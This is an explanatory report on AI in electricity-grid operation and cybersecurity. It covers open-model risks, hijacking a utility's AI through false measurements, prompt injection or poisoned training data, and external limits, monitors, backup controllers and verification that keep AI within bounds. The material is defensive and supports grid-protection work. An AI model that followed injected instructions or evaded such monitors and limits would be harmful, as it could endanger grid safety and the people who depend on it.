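Open models help defenders too. AISI points out that organisations can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing. A utility could ask an open model about its network without sending the details to another company, and could keep using the model if it lost its internet connection in a crisis. Some kinds of safety research also require access to a model's weights.

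The provider can't withdraw an open model or change how it works. This matters to defenders because those who relied on Mythos 5 lost it overnight in June 2026, under a government order they had no part in. Foreign utilities have even more reason to worry about losing access, because the order was aimed at users like their staff.

Open models are also less likely to refuse the engineer's question about the substation. A small utility that doesn't qualify for Specialized Access might get useful help from one straight away, but so could an attacker. The strictest closed services may therefore push some honest defenders towards weaker tools while doing little to stop attackers who already use open models.

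For most open models, the benefits to defenders probably justify the risk, because the models add little to what attackers can already get. That argument is much weaker for the first open model that can take over a well-defended network, because its developer could never undo the release. The developer could reduce the harm by first offering the model through a controlled service, so that manufacturers and utilities have time to find and repair flaws before the weights are published. A six-month delay would roughly double defenders' current lead, but only if other developers of similarly capable open models also waited.

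## How can AI that helps run a grid be kept within set limits?

AI companies' safeguards do little against hijacks, in which an attacker misdirects an AI that a utility already runs. Protection depends on how much the utility lets its AI do and what stands between the AI and the equipment.

### What does AI do in grids today?

AI that helps run a grid mostly forecasts and advises. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators used AI to plan and manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions.

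More recent reports describe similar uses. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, Duke Energy's agents have cut some of the preparation for connecting new power stations from two weeks to hours, but its engineers still make all the final decisions.

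AI's role in running the grid will probably grow. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Some AI already acts on equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that some modern industrial controllers run small trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models are mostly used on the office side, sometimes with data exported from the operational technology network.

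An AI system's name is a poor guide to what it is allowed to do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, from a German trade publisher, argues that the key distinction is between AI that can only read data and AI that can also change it. It describes a control-room system from the Fraunhofer research institute that is called an "agent" but had read-only access in its pilots. Another pilot, in grid planning, lets an AI write directly to the planning data.

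### How could someone misdirect it?

An AI that receives false measurements can make a bad decision while working as its designers intended. For example, some AI tools estimate how much power a line can safely carry in the current weather. Lines can safely carry less on hot, still days. If false data made such a day look cool and windy, the AI would set the limit too high, and operators who trusted that limit might overload the line.

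Language models have a further weakness because they take in instructions and information as the same kind of text. An attacker can plant an instruction in material that the AI reads for another purpose, an attack called prompt injection. An attacker might also corrupt a model's training data.

CISA also points out that if a utility collects its operational data in one place to train AI, anyone who steals the data will better understand how to cause physical effects. Attackers' lack of knowledge about particular sites is one of the main obstacles to causing a long blackout, so a utility that collects this data to improve its forecasts could weaken its own defences.

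No publicly known grid attack has worked by hijacking an AI. But a model can also become less accurate without an attacker, as conditions move away from those in its training data. Limits on what the AI can do help whether it has been hijacked or has become inaccurate, even before anyone knows which.

### What counts as a limit?

An AI's behaviour is bounded if engineers have defined a set of permitted actions, or of safe states for the equipment, and something other than the AI enforces it. For example, a separate controller could reject any command to run a generator above 450 megawatts. Telling the AI to stay below that limit isn't enough, because a misled AI may ignore the instruction.

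Safe states are harder to define than permitted actions. A car ten metres from a wall isn't safe if it needs twenty metres to stop. Engineers must therefore choose a safe set *S* that the equipment can always stay inside. For every state *x* in *S*, there must be a permitted action *u* such that the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), is also in *S* for every disturbance *d* that the engineers have planned for. If the equipment starts in *S* and the enforcing controller allows only such actions, the equipment will stay in *S* under any of those disturbances.

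The controller that enforces the limits also needs its own measurements. If it relies on the same false data as the AI, it may approve the AI's bad commands. The limits don't protect the grid if the AI, or an intruder using the AI's account, can change them.

### Advice and human approval

The tightest restriction is to let the AI read data and give advice but do nothing else. A looser one lets it prepare a command that a person must approve. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop. It warns that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

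Human approval works only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong. An operator who looks at the same false data as the AI will probably agree with it. CISA therefore suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings or the sound and vibration of a machine. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to notice its mistakes.

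Software that monitors the AI for strange advice can help, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose it checks the AI once a minute and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks. The staff would get about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. If an attacker misled the AI once that year, the staff could easily dismiss the real alarm.

People are also too slow to approve some actions, such as the first response to a sudden loss of generation.

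Even when a person approved a command, it may be hard to find out later why the AI suggested it. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". After an outage, engineers at such a utility might not know whether an attacker had misled the AI, and so whether it was safe to reconnect. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from the staff's.

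### Hard limits on commands

Suppose a utility lets an AI adjust the output of a 500-megawatt generator that is now producing 400 megawatts. A separate controller rejects any command that would change output by more than 10 megawatts (2% of capacity) a minute or move it outside a fixed range of 300 to 450 megawatts.

| Command from a misled AI | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the generator | Blocked | The AI may only change the output |
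| Drop to 300 megawatts at once | Blocked | Too fast |
| Climb slowly to 480 megawatts | Blocked at 450 | Outside the band |
| Drop by 10 megawatts while demand is rising | Allowed | Wrong, but within the limits |
| Drop by 10 megawatts a minute for ten minutes | Allowed | Ends at 300, the bottom of the band |
| Do the same at 40 generators together | Allowed | Each controller checks only its own generator |

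The limits work well for a single generator. The worst an attacker can do is lower its output by 100 megawatts over ten minutes, which would hardly affect a large grid. But an attacker who controlled 40 such generators could remove 4,000 megawatts in the same ten minutes, more than all of continental Europe's fastest reserve.

This wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout, because the decline would be slow enough to give operators several minutes to notice and bring up other power stations. On a cold evening with little spare capacity, though, there might not be enough stations to bring up.

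The utility could also limit how fast the whole fleet's output changes, to 100 megawatts a minute for example. The same decline would then take 40 minutes instead of ten. But the limit would also slow the AI when the grid needed a fast response. If another power station failed and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts, the 40 generators could replace it in about four minutes under their individual limits alone, but would need 15 minutes under the fleet limit.

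A limit on total output can also miss changes that cancel out. If output fell in one region and rose by the same amount in another, the total would stay the same, but the lines between the regions would carry more power. The utility would therefore also need limits on the lines. Engineers have to choose limits for the whole grid, since limits that protect every machine may still leave the grid at risk.

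### A backup controller

Fixed limits have to be strict enough for when the grid is under stress, so they make the AI somewhat less useful the rest of the time. An alternative is to give the AI more freedom while the grid is in good condition, and have a monitor hand control to a simple backup when the grid gets close to the boundary of safe operation.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose an island's grid must stay above 49 hertz, its frequency can fall by at most 0.2 hertz per second, and the backup needs three seconds to stop a fall. The monitor must then switch at 49 + 0.2 × 3 = 49.6 hertz. If the frequency could fall twice as fast, the switching point would be 50.2 hertz, which is above the normal 50, so the AI could never be in control. At that faster rate, a backup that needed only one second would lower the switching point to 49.4 hertz.

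The advantage of this design is that nobody has to understand the AI, because safety depends on the monitor and the backup, which can be simple enough to test thoroughly. An attacker might use false data to make the monitor switch to the backup unnecessarily, but if the backup had reliable data of its own, the grid would only run less efficiently for a while.

CISA recommends a similar fallback, to conventional automation or manual control, for any process that uses AI. It also advises utilities to decide in advance how badly an AI has to perform before they switch it off.

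### Can anyone prove that a controller stays inside its limits?

A simple controller can be mathematically proven to keep a grid within set limits. Suppose a grid is safe as long as its frequency stays within 0.5 hertz of its normal value. At each step, the controller removes 20% of the difference it measures from that value, while changes in supply and demand add at most 0.05 hertz in either direction. Starting from the edge of the safe range, the difference after one step is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45 hertz, which is still safe. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the grid stays safe however long the controller runs, which no number of tests could establish.

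The proof also shows how much false data the controller can tolerate. If its measurement is wrong by up to *e* hertz, the worst result after one step is 0.45 + 0.2*e*, which stays within 0.5 if *e* is at most 0.25. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who could falsify the measurement by more than that or disturb supply and demand by more than the engineers assumed.

Neural networks are much harder to keep within limits, because they don't follow one simple rule. *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, warns that finding a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". It describes a certificate as more promising. A certificate is a function that gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number never rises while the controller is running, and every dangerous state has a higher number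 than the starting state, the grid can't reach a dangerous state.

Finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one takes much less computation. A utility could therefore let an AI it doesn't trust search for one, and rely only on a small program that checks the answer. Ammann also describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, which may be easier than proving the neural network safe on its own.

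### What happened to Britain's Safeguarded AI programme?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started the Safeguarded AI programme partly to produce such guarantees. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could outperform existing operations in at least one field, such as balancing electricity grids.

The possible savings from using AI to help run a grid are large. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the annual cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at over £3 billion, partly because operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout and keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. It argues that safety limits the use of AI here more than ability does. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, which describes a project on coordinating flexible electricity use, says the lack of safety guarantees keeps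 system operators from adopting one promising kind of AI.

ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18 million plan to develop specialised AI and put the money into mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that ordinary AI was improving faster than he had expected. He thought other developers would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway.

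ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects could run to their scheduled end. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives as a reason that events had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might stay out of public hands. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that countries are now less likely to agree in time on a system in which powerful AI acts only through verified "gatekeepers".

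ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In early December 2026, it was inviting teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate red team attacks the results. The programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Grid balancing was still on its list of possible applications in June.

The change probably makes sense for utilities in the short term. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. It would help keep out attackers who want to hijack the utility's AI or use their own AI to attack the equipment. An American defence research programme has already built verified software that withstood sustained attacks by a red team, including on a helicopter with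 people on board. But Dalrymple's programme no longer prioritises a verified AI controller for a national grid, so utilities will probably have to rely on simpler limits for years.

### What does official guidance ask for?

CISA wrote its December 2025 guidance with two other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of six allied countries. The agencies advise utilities to consider first whether an established technology would do the job and, if they choose AI, to test it on separate equipment before connecting it to a working system. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

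A utility may also acquire AI unintentionally, because manufacturers have begun to build it into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell utilities to ask where a manufacturer has used AI, whether the device can work without constant access to the manufacturer's cloud, and how to switch the AI off. A large utility can write requirements on these points into a contract, but a small one may have to accept what the manufacturer offers.

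The advice is sound but voluntary, and it leaves the hardest choices to each utility. For instance, it sets no maximum rate of change for a generator and no limit on how many sites one AI may control. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office IT, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

### Has the gap for smaller sites closed?

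American grid regulation has had the same problem as the 40 generators, in that each part looks harmless on its own. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that only sites above a certain threshold had to follow the full set of cybersecurity standards. The analysis behind the threshold did not cover a coordinated attack on scattered sites all below it.

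The federal regulator, FERC, approved a remedy in March 2026. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires the owners of these "low-impact" systems to verify remote users, protect login details in transit, and detect malicious communications at sites with outside connections. The order affects 1,673 organisations, and FERC estimates that compliance will cost a small organisation about $34,000. GAO now lists its recommendation as implemented.

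The gap has narrowed, but low-impact sites still have fewer duties than larger ones. In a comment on the proposal, Tammer Haddad objected that utilities would have to detect intruders without having to do enough about them. FERC replied that utilities already need incident response plans, and it left stronger requirements to later work by NERC, which writes the standards. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but the standard has its own implementation plan, and Haddad had asked for faster implementation.

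The new rules would also do little against a hijacked AI. Its commands would come from a genuine account over an approved connection, so a utility could verify the user and find nothing malicious in the traffic. NERC plans to review its standards against emerging risks, including AI, but FERC notes that NERC's roadmap does not set a fixed timeline for each recommendation.

GAO also recommended in 2019 that the Department of Energy develop a complete plan for grid cybersecurity, partly because the department's risk assessment had used a model of only part of the grid, as it stood around 1980. The recommendation is still open, and as of March 2026 the department had no expected date for the plan.

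### What still works when the software fails?

Separated networks limit how far an attacker can get. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI, so the AI has no permanent way in. With a one-way link, a hijacked forecasting system could still give bad advice but couldn't send a command. A one-way link doesn't work for an AI that has to control equipment, which is a good reason to keep forecasting and control in separate systems.

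Independent safety devices protect equipment even if the AI and its operators are both wrong. If false weather data led them to overload a line, a protective relay would disconnect the line, as long as the AI couldn't change the relay's settings. This would protect the line but could still start a cascading blackout.

Running the grid by hand also becomes harder when an AI has used up the grid's spare capacity. Suppose a line has a fixed limit of 1,000 megawatts, and an AI raises it to 1,200 on a cool, windy day. If the line is carrying 1,150 megawatts when the staff stop trusting the AI, they have to move 150 megawatts to other lines or cut off some customers. The utility could keep enough capacity elsewhere to return to the fixed limit at any time, but it would lose some of the savings that were a reason to use the AI.

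Spare transformers shorten an outage if equipment is damaged, and utilities can save money by sharing them, but a pool large enough for accidents may be much too small for a coordinated attack. Suppose ten utilities each have an independent 10% chance of losing one large transformer in a year. Three shared spares that fit all ten utilities would be enough in about 99% of years. But an attack could damage one transformer at every utility at once, and seven utilities would then have to wait for a manufacturer to supply a replacement.

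Restoration drills should simulate the loss of the AI as well as the loss of power. CISA advises utilities to cover how to bypass or replace an AI in their emergency procedures. Staff who have practised a restart only with AI forecasts may not know how much power customers will draw once reconnected, so some drills should begin with the AI switched off and staff unsure whether to trust its most recent advice.
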